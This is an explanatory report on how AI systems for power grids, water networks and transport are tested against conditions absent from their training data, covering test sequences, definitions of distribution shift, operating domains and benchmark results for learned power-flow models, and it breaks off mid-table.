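# Testing AI for power, water and transport systems under conditions it was not trained on

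## Where AI is used in power, water and transport, and how it is tested before use

Power grids, water networks and transport systems have run on automatic control for decades. Relays cut off faulty lines, pumps start when a tank runs low, and signals keep trains apart, all following rules that engineers wrote by hand. Operators have since added machine learning, which is software that learns its behaviour from recorded data. It forecasts demand, flags faults, replaces slow physical calculations and, in some places, opens switches or steers vehicles. It builds on what engineers call operational technology, the sensors, controllers and control-room systems that monitor and move physical equipment.

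AI mistakes in these systems have physical effects. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), compares a bank, where a failing model might send someone a needless fraud alert, with an electric or water utility, where a failing control system might cut off power or water. Testing is hard because the situations in which a failure would do the most harm, such as a record cold snap, several faults in one hour or a flooded road at night, also have the least data for training and testing.

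### The jobs AI does

Forecasting is the oldest of these uses. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that carries about 90% of the state's electric load. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasting tools already in use, one for how much charge the state's batteries hold and one for large flexible loads, which are big customers that can change their consumption quickly. Both forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. They average the forecasts of seven regression models, and a separate neural network supplies an additional forecast for some extreme weather. If a forecast overstates the charge in the batteries, operators may have too little power at the evening peak and need to buy emergency supply or, at worst, disconnect customers.

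A second use of AI is to approximate power-flow calculations. A power-flow solution gives the voltage at every node of a grid and the flow on every line for given generation and demand. Optimal power flow searches for the cheapest generator settings that respect all the limits. The equations are nonlinear and take time to solve, but a surrogate model trained on thousands of solved cases can return an approximate answer almost at once. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, describes this use, along with a hybrid in which a neural network proposes an action and a physics-based check verifies it. Without such a check, a wrong answer could overload a line, which would then disconnect and shift its load onto neighbouring lines.

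In water networks, leak detection usually starts from flow and pressure readings. A model learns how much water a district normally uses at each hour, and an unexplained excess at three in the morning suggests a leak. Missing a leak wastes water and can wash away the ground under a road, while a false alarm sends a crew to dig up an undamaged pipe. Firefighters drawing from a hydrant produce a similar signal to a burst main, so the model has to distinguish between two events that are both rare in its records.

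When AI is used for control, its output moves equipment. A learned pump controller might fill a water tower when electricity is cheap and let it drain during the morning peak. If it lets the tower run too low, pressure falls and dirty groundwater can enter through cracks in the pipes. If it stops a pump too abruptly, the pressure surge can burst a main. In power systems, Stewart and colleagues report that researchers have studied deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, for battery dispatch and network switching. Their example from actual operation is Entergy Louisiana, where an AI system that uses smart-meter data has reportedly prevented 536 outages by automatically rerouting power and isolating faults. That figure depends on an estimate of how many outages would have happened without the system, and utilities were already using automatic switches to isolate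 faults before they added machine learning.

Road vehicles use AI for perception. A model turns camera images, and often radar and laser measurements, into a list of objects with their positions and speeds. The driving software plans around that list, so the car may not brake for a pedestrian the model missed, or may brake hard in moving traffic for an obstacle that does not exist.

The last job for AI is advising people. California's grid operator, CAISO, is piloting an assistant called OATI Genie. Operators there have traditionally reviewed structured data and free-text reports of equipment outages by hand, often under time pressure. The assistant extracts the relevant terms, matches them with weather and sensor data and summarises the likely effect on the grid. If the summary omits a power line that is out of service, an operator could approve a second outage that the grid cannot withstand.

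### Systems that advise and systems that act

AI that controls equipment directly needs different tests from AI whose output goes to a person first. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies from seven countries, sorts AI uses by how close they are to the machinery. It places predictive models mostly at the levels from field devices up to site-wide supervision, and large language models in the business networks above. Some local controllers already run small pre-trained models, for example to balance loads or hold a process in a known safe state. The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, and say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

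However, having a human in the loop helps less than it might seem. The same guidance warns that operators who rely on AI can miss critical information when the AI fails to flag it, and can lose the skill to run the plant by hand. False alarms add to their workload and distract them. Tests of an advisory tool therefore need to cover both its output and what a busy operator does with it. For a system that acts on its own, the main additional questions are how quickly a wrong command causes damage and whether anything can stop it in time.

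### How widely operators use it

Surveys of power companies support a more modest claim than that of Pendleton and colleagues, who write that AI "is becoming essential" to managing the energy grid and keeping transport safe. In POWER, a trade magazine, Andrew Bordine of the company Actalent cites an October 2025 survey of more than 160 executives in utilities, oil and gas, and renewables, in which 96% called AI a strategic focus and 42% were still exploring it or in the early stages of implementation. Deloitte surveyed executives from 60 investor-owned American utilities in April 2026. T&D World's *Deloitte: Utilities Increasing AI, Geospatial Investments to Strengthen Grid Resilience* reports that the most mature uses were equipment inspection, condition monitoring, early fault detection and outage management, with planning and system design further behind. In both surveys, executives were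 reporting on their own companies, and "deployed" can mean anything from use at one substation to use across a whole network.

The individual cases show the same spread. The table gives their status according to the 2025 reports by ERCOT and by Stewart and colleagues.

| System | Advises or acts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT battery and large-load forecasts | Advises | In use |
| Entergy Louisiana outage prevention | Acts | In use |
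| ERCOT detection of faulty market prices | Advises | In development |
| CAISO outage assistant | Advises | Pilot |
| Southwest Power Pool studies of new generator connections | Advises | Pilot expected in winter 2025–26 |
| Faster optimal power flow at ERCOT | Not settled | Possible future use |

Less information is available about water. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure*, which describes a project with the UK's AI Security Institute, lists predictive maintenance, monitoring and demand forecasting among the uses in sectors such as energy and water. It also reports limited knowledge of where operators have deployed these tools and how much they now depend on them. Water Online's *AI Is Already Entering The Water Sector*, by six authors who work on the sector, still treats what a utility should do with generative AI as an open practical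 question. Transport has at least one clear case of routine use in Waymo's taxi service without human drivers, which opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

### Training data, test data and what a score assumes

A model learns from its training data, which for a demand forecaster might be five years of hourly consumption and weather records. The training distribution is the range of conditions in the source of those records and how often each occurs. Before training, developers set some records aside as held-out test data. They fit the model on the rest and measure its error on the held-out records, to guard against a model that has only memorised its examples.

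A model's test score depends on how developers split the records into training and test data. If they pick test hours at random, nearly every test hour falls just before or after a training hour with almost the same weather and demand, so the score overstates the model's accuracy. Splitting by date, with training on the first four years and testing on the fifth, is closer to real use.

Even a careful split gives an average over the conditions in the test records. If a share *p* of the test days is unusual, then

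average error = (1 − *p*) × error on ordinary days + *p* × error on unusual days.

Suppose a forecaster is wrong by 2% on 360 ordinary days and by 15% on the five coldest. Its average error for the year is about 2.2%, which looks excellent, but its largest errors fall on the days when the grid has no generation to spare. If the test year was mild, the score doesn't measure how the forecaster performs in severe cold.

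The score predicts future performance only if future conditions are of the same kinds as the recorded ones, in roughly the same proportions. In infrastructure, they often are not. Stewart and colleagues point to data centres, whose consumption depends on computing work instead of the weather or the time of day. A forecaster trained before a large data centre opened could pass every test on old records and then make inaccurate forecasts the following month. CISA lists this gradual loss of accuracy as model drift, and ERCOT expects to retune its models continuously because its grid keeps changing. Apart from these lasting shifts, a system can also face single out-of-distribution conditions, roughly those that are absent from the training data or very rare in it.

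Average scores also influence purchasing decisions. CISA's guidance includes a fictional assessment of an AI tool meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Its targets are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness. The only risk listed is that the owner replaces equipment too early. The more serious error, a failure that the tool does not predict, is covered only indirectly, by a requirement for reliable detection. A tool could meet all three targets by predicting common faults, even if it missed every rare one.

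### The usual order of tests

Test sequences vary, and legal duties differ by sector and country, but developers tend to start with cheap, safe tests and move to expensive, realistic ones. The pump controller is one example.

Developers first test an AI pump controller for a water network by feeding it past demand and tank levels and checking the commands it produces. This exposes gross errors quickly. But the records only show how the network responded to the commands operators gave at the time, not how the pressure would have changed if the controller had started a different pump.

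A simulator fills that gap. The controller sends its commands to a hydraulic model of the network, which calculates the new pressures and levels and returns them. Developers can simulate a burst main, a power cut at a pumping station or both at once, whether or not either has ever happened. Bordine recommends that utilities start with a digital twin (a detailed software model of their own system) that has no physical connection to the grid. The results depend on how accurate the model is, though, and Stewart and colleagues describe good grid models as a challenge in their own right.

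In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real control equipment that will run the software to the simulated network. The simulator must run in real time. It supplies the electrical signals that the sensors would send, and the equipment responds as it would on site. This test can reveal faults that a pure software test can miss, such as a command that arrives half a second late, a sensor value in the wrong units, or a controller that restarts after a voltage dip. CISA asks owners to check for delays and incompatible equipment as they would for any new control system, though it advises separate test infrastructure only "if possible".

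The next step is shadow mode, in which the controller receives live data from the real network and calculates commands while the old system stays in control. Engineers record both sets of commands and study where they differ. For a model that forecasts demand, this is almost a complete test, because the forecast can be compared with actual demand, which doesn't depend on it. Shadow mode tests a controller only partially, because the network responds to the old system's commands, so when the AI's command differs, engineers can't observe what it would have done.

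After that, the operator allows limited use. For example, the AI might control pumps in one pressure zone during quiet hours, with fixed limits on pump speed and staff watching. CISA recommends that every AI-enabled process be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and a limited trial is a good time to check that this fallback works. The Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, plans a similarly cautious approach for its connection studies. These studies now take 18 to 27 months, and its AI tool could shorten them by up to 80%, but applicants will keep access to the conventional study as a baseline.

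The most realistic tests tend to contain the fewest unusual conditions. A simulator can run thousands of strange situations overnight, but its model of the network may be wrong. Shadow mode and limited use involve the real network, but only in the weather and faults that happen to occur during the trial. A three-month trial in a mild spring provides very little evidence of how the AI will perform in August.

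### How engineers tested for the unusual before machine learning

Grid engineers have long dealt with this problem mainly through the N-1 criterion, which requires a grid with N components to keep working after the loss of any one. Engineers check this on a computer model of the grid at a given level of demand. They remove one line, recalculate the flows, and confirm that every remaining line and every voltage stays within its limits. Then they restore the line and repeat the test for each of the other components. If a loss would overload something, operators change how much each power plant generates in advance to prevent the overload. After a real failure, they adjust the system again so that it can survive another.

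The method depends on a finite list and on equations that hold whether or not a given line has ever failed. It is limited by the number of possible combinations. A grid with 5,000 components needs 5,000 single-loss cases but has about 12.5 million possible pairs, and a storm can take out more than two lines at once. Engineers therefore add selected combinations of components that could fail from the same cause, such as two circuits on the same towers.

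Machine learning may help to widen that search. ERCOT's optimal power flow calculation is so slow with such failures included that staff must limit how many studies they run in real time, and ERCOT lists a faster, learned version as a possible use. But a surrogate model trained only on cases with every line in service has no examples of the grid with a line missing, which is the situation that an N-1 study examines. Its developers have to deliberately include those cases in both the training and test data. This is harder for a road-perception model, because there is no parts list to draw the cases from.

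## What makes a condition out-of-distribution

A surrogate model trained only on the intact grid faces an out-of-distribution condition the first time a line trips. So does a road camera trained only in daylight on its first night of use. It is less clear whether the coldest week on record is out-of-distribution for a demand forecaster. These situations differ in what has changed, and a test that detects one kind of change can miss another.

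### The formal definition

Write *x* for a model's input and *y* for the outcome it should predict. For a demand forecaster, *x* might be the temperature, the hour and recent demand, and *y* the demand an hour later. The training distribution, p_train(x, y), gives how often each combination of input and outcome occurs in the conditions that produced the training records. The distribution in service is p_use(x, y). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, counts the data met in use as out-of-distribution whenever the two differ:

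p_train(x, y) ≠ p_use(x, y).

Defining out-of-distribution as any difference between the training and operating distributions makes the term very easy to satisfy. A summer with twice the usual number of hot days would qualify, even if the training records contain hundreds of similar days. The definition also applies to whole populations of data, so it can't be used to decide whether a single moment, such as next Tuesday at 5 p.m., is out-of-distribution.

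A distribution shift is a lasting difference between the two distributions. An out-of-distribution condition is a single input or situation that is absent from the training distribution or has negligible probability under it. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for image models, builds on the second definition and targets data with arbitrarily small probability density under a reference distribution. In practice, someone has to choose a cut-off ε and treat an input x as out-of-distribution when p_train(x) < ε.

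### What can change

The joint distribution splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x).

The factor p(x) gives how often each input occurs, and p(y | x) gives the spread of outcomes for a given input.

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that alters p(x) but not p(y | x). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The right label for a pedestrian stays the same, but brightness and contrast are at levels rare in the training images.

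Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), the probability of an outcome given the input. Suppose many households in a suburb buy electric cars. A 15 °C Tuesday evening that used to bring 40 MW of demand may now bring 48 MW. The temperature and hour look normal, so checking those inputs alone won't reveal the problem.

The system itself can also change. *Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening* (2026) calls the result an operator shift. For example, a line outage changes the grid's admittance matrix, the table of how easily current flows between nodes. Power reroutes through the remaining lines, so the same generation and demand at every node now produce different voltages. This can happen even when the distribution of inputs stays exactly the same.

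A change in which power lines are open also changes p(y | x), but it needs separate treatment in testing because engineers usually know much more about it than about changes in behaviour. The control room generally has a record of which lines are open, and the power-flow equations give the new relation, so developers can generate as many test cases as they like. They have no equation for a suburb's charging habits five years from now. A water leak falls between these cases because it is a physical change in the network that nobody has recorded yet. *Investigating the Suitability of Concept Drift Detection for Detecting Leakages* (Vaquet, Hinder and Hammer, 2024) treats leaks as concept drift, which is the same kind of change viewed over time.

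The classification also depends on what developers include in the model's input, *x*. Graph neural networks take the grid's nodes and connections as part of their input, so a line outage is partly a change in inputs. *Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation* argues that giving the model the new layout is still not enough to correct its answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) varies the layout, the loads or both to separate their effects, combining 50 layouts of a standard 14-node test grid with several load patterns, including high, low and skewed loads. *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* (2026) also considers transfer to grids of a different size.

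The split into p(x) and p(y | x) is hard to apply where the training inputs and the new inputs don't overlap. If the coldest hour in the records was −5 °C, the records give no value for p_train(y | x) at −15 °C, so the data alone cannot show whether the relation between temperature and demand continues or changes there. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) calls the usual definition of a changed relation ill-defined in this situation. Both it and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) instead pair new inputs with training inputs by optimal transport, a way of moving one distribution onto the other with little total movement, and compare the outcomes of each pair. This gives a usable number, but it compares demand at −15 °C with demand at some warmer temperature, while a grid operator wants to know whether the old curve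 still holds at −15 °C. Answering that requires knowledge of the equipment, such as whether heat pumps switch to less efficient resistance heating in severe cold.

### Rare conditions, sensor faults and manipulated inputs

A rare condition that appears in the training data is not necessarily out-of-distribution, but the model may predict it as badly as one that is, because ordinary days dominate training. Ordinary days also dominate the average score. Developers can give the rare days more weight in training or report their error separately, but both require records of the condition.

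The boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution conditions is blurred because developers know the training distribution only through a sample. A cold snap that occurs once in 20 years on average has about a 77% chance of being absent from a five-year record (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). If it is absent, the model has no example of it, and engineers would be wise to treat it as out-of-distribution even though it belongs to the climate that produced the data. Similarly, Hodge and colleagues treat a traffic sign that appears in only a few training images as outside the region the model covers.

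Unfamiliar conditions also differ from ordinary randomness. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, distinguishes the risk posed by normal fluctuations in solar power, prices and demand from anomalies such as heatwave demand, storm damage and ageing cables. More data would reduce the uncertainty about a new kind of storm damage, but it wouldn't make a passing cloud predictable.

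A sensor fault can produce a wrong reading even when the physical condition is ordinary. Hodge and colleagues include such faults among the causes of covariate shift, giving the example of software that reads a Fahrenheit temperature as Celsius. This classification is reasonable because the model's inputs have changed. But the remedy is to repair the sensor or correct the units, and retraining on the bad readings could make the problem worse.

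A faulty reading can look normal. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, describe a scaling error that turns an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000 feet, a normal value for the take-off model receiving it. They suggest cross-checking against an independent input. A pressure sensor stuck at its long-run average is even harder to notice, because each reading is typical and only the sequence is unusual. In water networks, real changes in consumption complicate the check. *Model Based Explanations of Concept Drift* (2023) simulates two sensor faults in a network called L-Town and notes that holidays, weather and large sports events also change the pressure readings in complex ways.

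Deliberate manipulation differs from natural shift mainly in its cause. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two by malicious intent to create changes too small to notice. The resulting inputs can be very close to the training data, as Zhang notes, and still produce a wrong answer. A test that samples increasingly harsh weather would probably miss these inputs, because an attacker looks for the small change that most affects the model's output.

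### The operating domain

A system's operating domain is the set of stated conditions it has been approved for. The idea comes from self-driving vehicles, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues for extending it to AI systems in general. A German specification from 2025 contains a version for rail. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which discusses that specification, gives the example of a model that inspects photographs of welds. The model's domain limits image brightness and allows the part to be rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and displaced by up to 5 millimetres.

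Such limits describe the conditions people want the system to handle, which may differ from the training distribution that the data came from. For example, an operator might approve a demand forecaster for −10 °C to 40 °C when its training records run from −4 °C to 44 °C, with plenty of hours above 40 °C. The lower limit extends past the records because the grid has to cope with colder mornings, and the upper limit is 40 °C because the forecaster's errors above that temperature were too large.

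| | Inside the training distribution | Outside the training distribution |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the operating domain** | 20 °C | −9 °C |
| **Outside the operating domain** | 42 °C | −18 °C |

The −9 °C morning is the most worrying entry because the forecaster is fully approved to run but has no relevant data. Kaakai and colleagues address a similar gap in their take-off example. The approved altitudes start at 1,300 feet below sea level, but there are too few records of take-offs from such low airfields. They therefore restrict the learned model to sea level and above, and other functions must cover the rest. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) also treats "in-domain" and "in-distribution" as separate requirements on a model's inputs.

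Another way to close the gap would be to derive the operating domain from the data. Experts usually write the domain by hand early in development, but *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes a data-based procedure. This could make the approval reflect more accurately which conditions the data covers, but the operator will still need another forecast when a −9 °C morning occurs.

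A domain can also omit a variable that matters. Kaakai and colleagues define their take-off domain by altitude and Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound), but not by air temperature. Warmer air lowers the Mach number for a given airspeed, so the model can receive a combination that is within the domain but wrong for the actual conditions. They warn that monitoring may not detect this, since detecting it would require the missing temperature.

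### Ordinary values in an unfamiliar combination

Separate limits on each variable also allow combinations that make no sense. In the take-off example, zero speed and an altitude of 15,000 feet are each within their limits, but Kaakai and colleagues exclude the pair because no runway exists at that height. Correlated grid data have the same problem, and there one can measure how unfamiliar a combination is.

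Temperature and electricity demand on summer afternoons might, for example, have a correlation of 0.9 because of air conditioning. If each is standardised to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the point (2, 2) is a hot afternoon with high demand, and (2, −2) is an equally hot afternoon with low demand. Considered separately, the temperature and demand values are equally ordinary, because each is two standard deviations from its mean.

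The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the centre of the data, allowing for correlation:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

Here μ is the list of means and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each quantity varies and how they vary together. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, and Σ⁻¹ is the matrix inverse of Σ. For two standardised quantities *a* and *b* with correlation ρ, the formula becomes

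D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²).

For (2, 2), this gives (4 − 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 ≈ 4.2, so D ≈ 2.1. For (2, −2), the middle term changes sign, giving (4 + 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 = 80 and D ≈ 8.9.

The training data form a long, thin cloud along the diagonal, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 along its length and only 0.32 across its width. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the centre, but the first lies along the cloud's length and the second lies far off to the side. If the data follow a normal distribution, about 12% of afternoons are at least as unusual as (2, 2), compared with about 4 in a billion billion for (2, −2). An afternoon like (2, −2) could still happen, for instance after a storm has cut off a third of the customers. The probability is so small because it is based on the pattern in the training data, which doesn't account for such an event.

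Tests that vary one quantity at a time have a serious weakness because they miss conditions in which both quantities are far from average. Starting from an average afternoon, a tester might raise the temperature to 2 while holding demand at 0, then reset the temperature and raise demand to 2. This covers the usual range of each quantity but misses the hot afternoon with low demand, and even the common hot afternoon with high demand. The two tested points, (2, 0) and (0, 2), are also unusual, each at a distance of about 4.6.

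The formula works best when the data form a single oval cloud. Over a year, demand is high in both hot and cold weather, so the cloud bends into a U and the overall correlation between temperature and demand may be close to zero. The formula could then assign a modest distance to a mild day with very high demand, even if the records contain no similar day. Fitting the formula to each season separately would help.

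### Is the term well defined?

With two inputs, the training data can be plotted as a cloud of points. A forecaster that uses the past week's hourly demand has 168 inputs, not counting weather, and with that many, almost every combination of values is new in some respect. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) makes this precise with the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the training points. It cites a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions. When *d* is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d. For 100 dimensions that is about 11 trillion points, while five years of hourly records provide about 44,000.

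Real data gave a similar result. Balestriero and colleagues took ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and described each one by numbers from inside a trained network. With 10 of those numbers, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20 it was 26%, and with 30 only 1%. Networks still classify images outside the hull well, so being outside it doesn't by itself mean that a model will fail. Correlation between inputs puts more new points inside the hull only if it confines the data to a flat space of fewer dimensions. It doesn't help if the data lie on a curve that winds through all the dimensions.

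A condition's probability density depends on how developers represent the input. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that a reversible change of variables can make a rare-looking point look common, even when the density is known exactly. Suppose wind speeds of 5 and 10 metres per second have equal density. If a developer records the cube of the speed instead, because wind power depends on it, the density at 10 becomes a quarter of that at 5, although the weather is the same. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't affect the Mahalanobis distance, but taking the logarithm of demand would change it.

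There is also no natural cut-off between in-distribution and out-of-distribution conditions. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of small photographs in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55% and 38%. It is hard to say at which step the images became out-of-distribution. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, also found a gradual decline. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, object that researchers use the term for several different things, so progress on one can be mistaken for progress on all of them.

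These objections rule out a universal definition, but an engineer can still call a condition out-of-distribution for a particular system after stating the reference data, the variables and the cut-off. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, also leaves the meaning of "distribution" to the application. For a summer demand forecaster, an engineer has good physical reasons to consider temperature and demand together.

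Guérin and colleagues ask more directly whether the model is still right. They define its scope as the set of inputs on which its answer matches the truth. For a forecaster, that would need a tolerance, such as an error below 3%. An afternoon slightly hotter than any on record can be within scope if air conditioners respond as they did before. The evening in the suburb full of electric cars is out of scope, even if the temperature and hour are familiar, because the relation the model learned no longer holds.

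Engineers can tell whether the relation a model learned still holds only by checking whether its output is correct. They can check a power-flow surrogate at once by putting its predicted voltages into the physical equations and seeing whether power balances at every node. For a demand forecast, they learn the true demand only after the operator has acted, so a warning about unfamiliar inputs is still useful, even though it is indirect. In testing, engineers can also look for conditions where they have a physical reason to expect the relation to change. For example, demand may stop rising with temperature once most air conditioners are running at full power.

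## How forecasting and grid models perform on unseen conditions

Researchers can directly measure a surrogate model's errors under conditions that no grid has met, because the power-flow equations still give correct answers there. Demand forecasters are harder to test, since nobody can calculate how much electricity a city would have used in weather it has never had.

### Power flow and optimal power flow

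Engineers describe a grid as a set of nodes, called buses, connected by lines. A bus can have generators, customers or both. Alternating current carries active power, which does useful work, and reactive power, which moves back and forth without doing useful work but affects the voltage. In a power-flow calculation, engineers start from the demand at each bus and the output and voltage setting of each generator. They solve for the remaining voltages, which determine the flow on every line. One generator, at the "slack bus", has no fixed output and covers any difference between total supply and total demand.

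The standard method, Newton-Raphson, starts from a guess at the voltages and corrects it repeatedly until the power entering every bus equals the power leaving it. Sometimes the calculation fails to converge, either because no solution exists or because the first guess was too far from one. Engineers call the full calculation AC power flow. A faster approximation, DC power flow, assumes every voltage has its nominal magnitude and ignores the resistance of the lines, which makes the equations linear.

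In optimal power flow, the generator outputs are unknown too, and the task is to find the cheapest ones that stay within every limit. Suppose a city can buy power from a distant plant at $20 per megawatt-hour, over a line that carries at most 200 MW, or from a local plant at $50. Below 200 MW of demand, the cheapest plan is to buy all the power from the distant plant. At 260 MW, the line is full, so the local plant must supply the other 60 MW, and the total cost is $7,000 an hour.

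A model trained only on demand below 200 MW has no example in which the local plant runs. If it continues the pattern in its data, it will send all 260 MW down the line, at $5,200 an hour. That plan looks 26% cheaper than the correct one but overloads the line by 30%.

### Heavier demand and new limits

In *ML-OPF-Bench*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of failure for 11 methods of solving the DC problem and 12 of solving the AC problem. They used a standard 118-bus grid with 54 generators, 99 loads and 186 lines. Each model trained on 10,000 cases, which they made by varying the loads at random around their usual values, with a standard deviation of 12%, and solving the optimal power flow each time. They then tested each model on 1,000 more cases from the same distribution and, without retraining, on two shifted sets.

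The mild shift raises the standard deviation of the loads to 25% and keeps the grid's limits unchanged. The severe shift uses a published heavy-load version of the same grid, with congested lines and different operating limits. The table gives the error in generator output for five of the DC methods, as a percentage of the average correct output. It also gives the largest line overload in each severe case, averaged over those cases.

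| DC method | Familiar demand | Mild shift | Severe shift | Worst-line overload, severe shift | Time per case, severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 1.0% | 2.1% | 79.3% | 146% | 0.1 ms |
| Simple neural network | 0.7% | 1.5% | 78.0% | 146% | 0.4 ms |
| Graph neural network | 1.1% | 2.2% | 65.5% | 206% | 3.0 ms |
| Network trained with penalties for breaking limits | 0.4% | 0.8% | 66.4% | 212% | 0.4 ms |
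| The same kind of network, with its output corrected by optimisation | 0.4% | 1.0% | 13.2% | 0% | 7.4 ms |

The simple network has two hidden layers and takes the demand at each bus as input. On the DC problem, its error roughly doubled under the mild shift and rose about 110-fold under the severe one. Its DC plans under the severe shift cost 29% less on average than the correct ones, for the same reason as the $5,200 plan above. On the AC problem, its error rose from 0.3% to 1.5% under the mild shift and to 87.1% under the severe one.

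The graph network, which passes information along the grid's connections, did even worse on the AC problem. Its error rose from 1.0% to 7.2% under the mild shift. Under the severe shift, Newton-Raphson did not converge for any of its proposed generator settings, so no error could be reported. The AC scores cover only the cases that converged, which can make a method that fails on the hardest cases look better than it is. On a 300-bus grid with familiar demand, the graph network's 6.6% error covers only 38% of the test cases.

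The 78% figure, though, reflects two changes that the test doesn't separate. The severe set has heavier demand and different limits, but the simple network's inputs contain only the demand. Even a model that had learned the original problem perfectly would have given wrong answers wherever the new limits changed the best plan. In the previous section's terms, both p(x) and p(y | x) changed.

This also explains why the training penalties didn't help. They discouraged the network from breaking the original grid's limits, but the severe test has different limits. Liu and colleagues found violations of the same magnitude in all five physics-informed methods they compared with the simple network.

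Two methods kept violations low under the severe shift, and both do extra calculation after the network has given its answer. In the DC problem, the correction takes the network's proposed outputs P̂ and finds the closest set of outputs P that satisfies the current limits:

minimise ½‖P − P̂‖², with P inside all the limits and supply equal to demand.

In the two-plant example, this would cut the distant plant's output from 260 MW to 200 MW and add 60 MW from the local one. On the 118-bus grid, it removed every violation, at a cost 3.8% above the lowest possible. It was about 16 times slower than the simple network but still far faster than a conventional DC solver, which took 420 ms per case on the same grid under familiar demand.

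The AC version saves no time at this size. It runs a power flow on the network's proposed solution, checks the limits and, if any check fails, solves the whole problem with a conventional optimiser. Every test case from familiar conditions failed the check. The method matched the reference answers almost exactly, mostly because of the optimiser, but it took about 600 ms per case under the severe shift, compared with 433 ms for a conventional solver alone under familiar conditions. On the 300-bus grid, the method was about nine times faster than the conventional solver, but its recovery step failed on 10.8% of cases.

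Both methods also received the new limits, but the simple network did not. Their results show how well an optimiser adapts to the current grid, but provide little evidence about whether the network in each method generalises.

### What average error leaves out

A surrogate can predict every voltage closely and still get the line flows badly wrong, because the flow on a line depends on the difference between the voltages at its two ends. In the DC approximation, the flow is the difference between the two voltage angles divided by the line's reactance, a measure of how strongly the line opposes alternating current. If the true angles are 0.100 and 0.095 radians and the reactance is 0.05, the flow is 0.005 / 0.05 = 0.10. If the model predicts angles of 0.101 and 0.094, each is wrong by about 1%, but the resulting flow is 0.14, which is 40% too high.

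Grid researchers therefore also check whether power balances at every bus. If the predicted voltages leave active power Δpᵢ and reactive power Δqᵢ unaccounted for at bus *i*, the size of the mismatch is

|ΔSᵢ| = √(Δpᵢ² + Δqᵢ²).

In a real grid, the power mismatch at each bus is zero. A large mismatch means the predicted state is impossible, since power would have to appear at the bus or vanish from it.

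A limit violation is a different problem. The predicted state may be physically possible, but it would overload a line, push a generator past its rating or take a voltage out of its safe range. For lines, Liu and colleagues find the worst overload in each test case and then average over the *N* cases:

violation = (1/N) Σ max over lines of [ |flow| / rating − 1 ]₊,

where [ ]₊ turns negative values into zero. A result of 0.01 is a 1% overload. Taking the worst line first makes a big difference. If one of the 186 lines is 50% overloaded and the rest are fine, the average overload across all the lines is below 0.3%, but protection equipment may still disconnect the overloaded line.

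Total cost can also hide violations. On the 300-bus DC problem, linear regression broke network limits, but its total cost was within 0.003% of the correct value because it set some generators too high and others too low, and these errors cancelled out.

Accuracy and safety do not necessarily improve together. When Liu and colleagues increased the training set of the simple DC network from 1,000 to 35,000 cases, its error fell from 1.8% to 0.3%. The average worst breach of a generator limit moved up and down, starting at 0.001 and ending at 0.013 in per-unit terms (multiples of a base power chosen for the grid). Both values are small, but the extra data clearly didn't remove the breaches.

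An average over buses, like an average over lines, can hide large errors at individual points. *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* tests models on a 500-bus grid they were not trained on. In one setting, the mismatch averaged 17 across buses but reached 775 at the worst one.

### Missing lines and unfamiliar grids

In *PF∆*, Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2025) published 859,800 solved power-flow cases on six grids, from 14 to 2,000 buses. They varied demand and generator settings and removed up to two lines or generators, which covers the single losses of the N-1 criterion and some double losses. They also included cases at the limit of what the grid can carry, where the equations would have no solution if demand rose any further.

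They trained three graph neural networks on the 118-bus grid with different mixtures of these cases. CANOS-PF, their adaptation of a model designed for optimal power flow, was the most accurate of the three on the intact grid and on outages. The table shows its average mismatch in per-unit terms.

| Training cases | Intact grid | One component out | Two out | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
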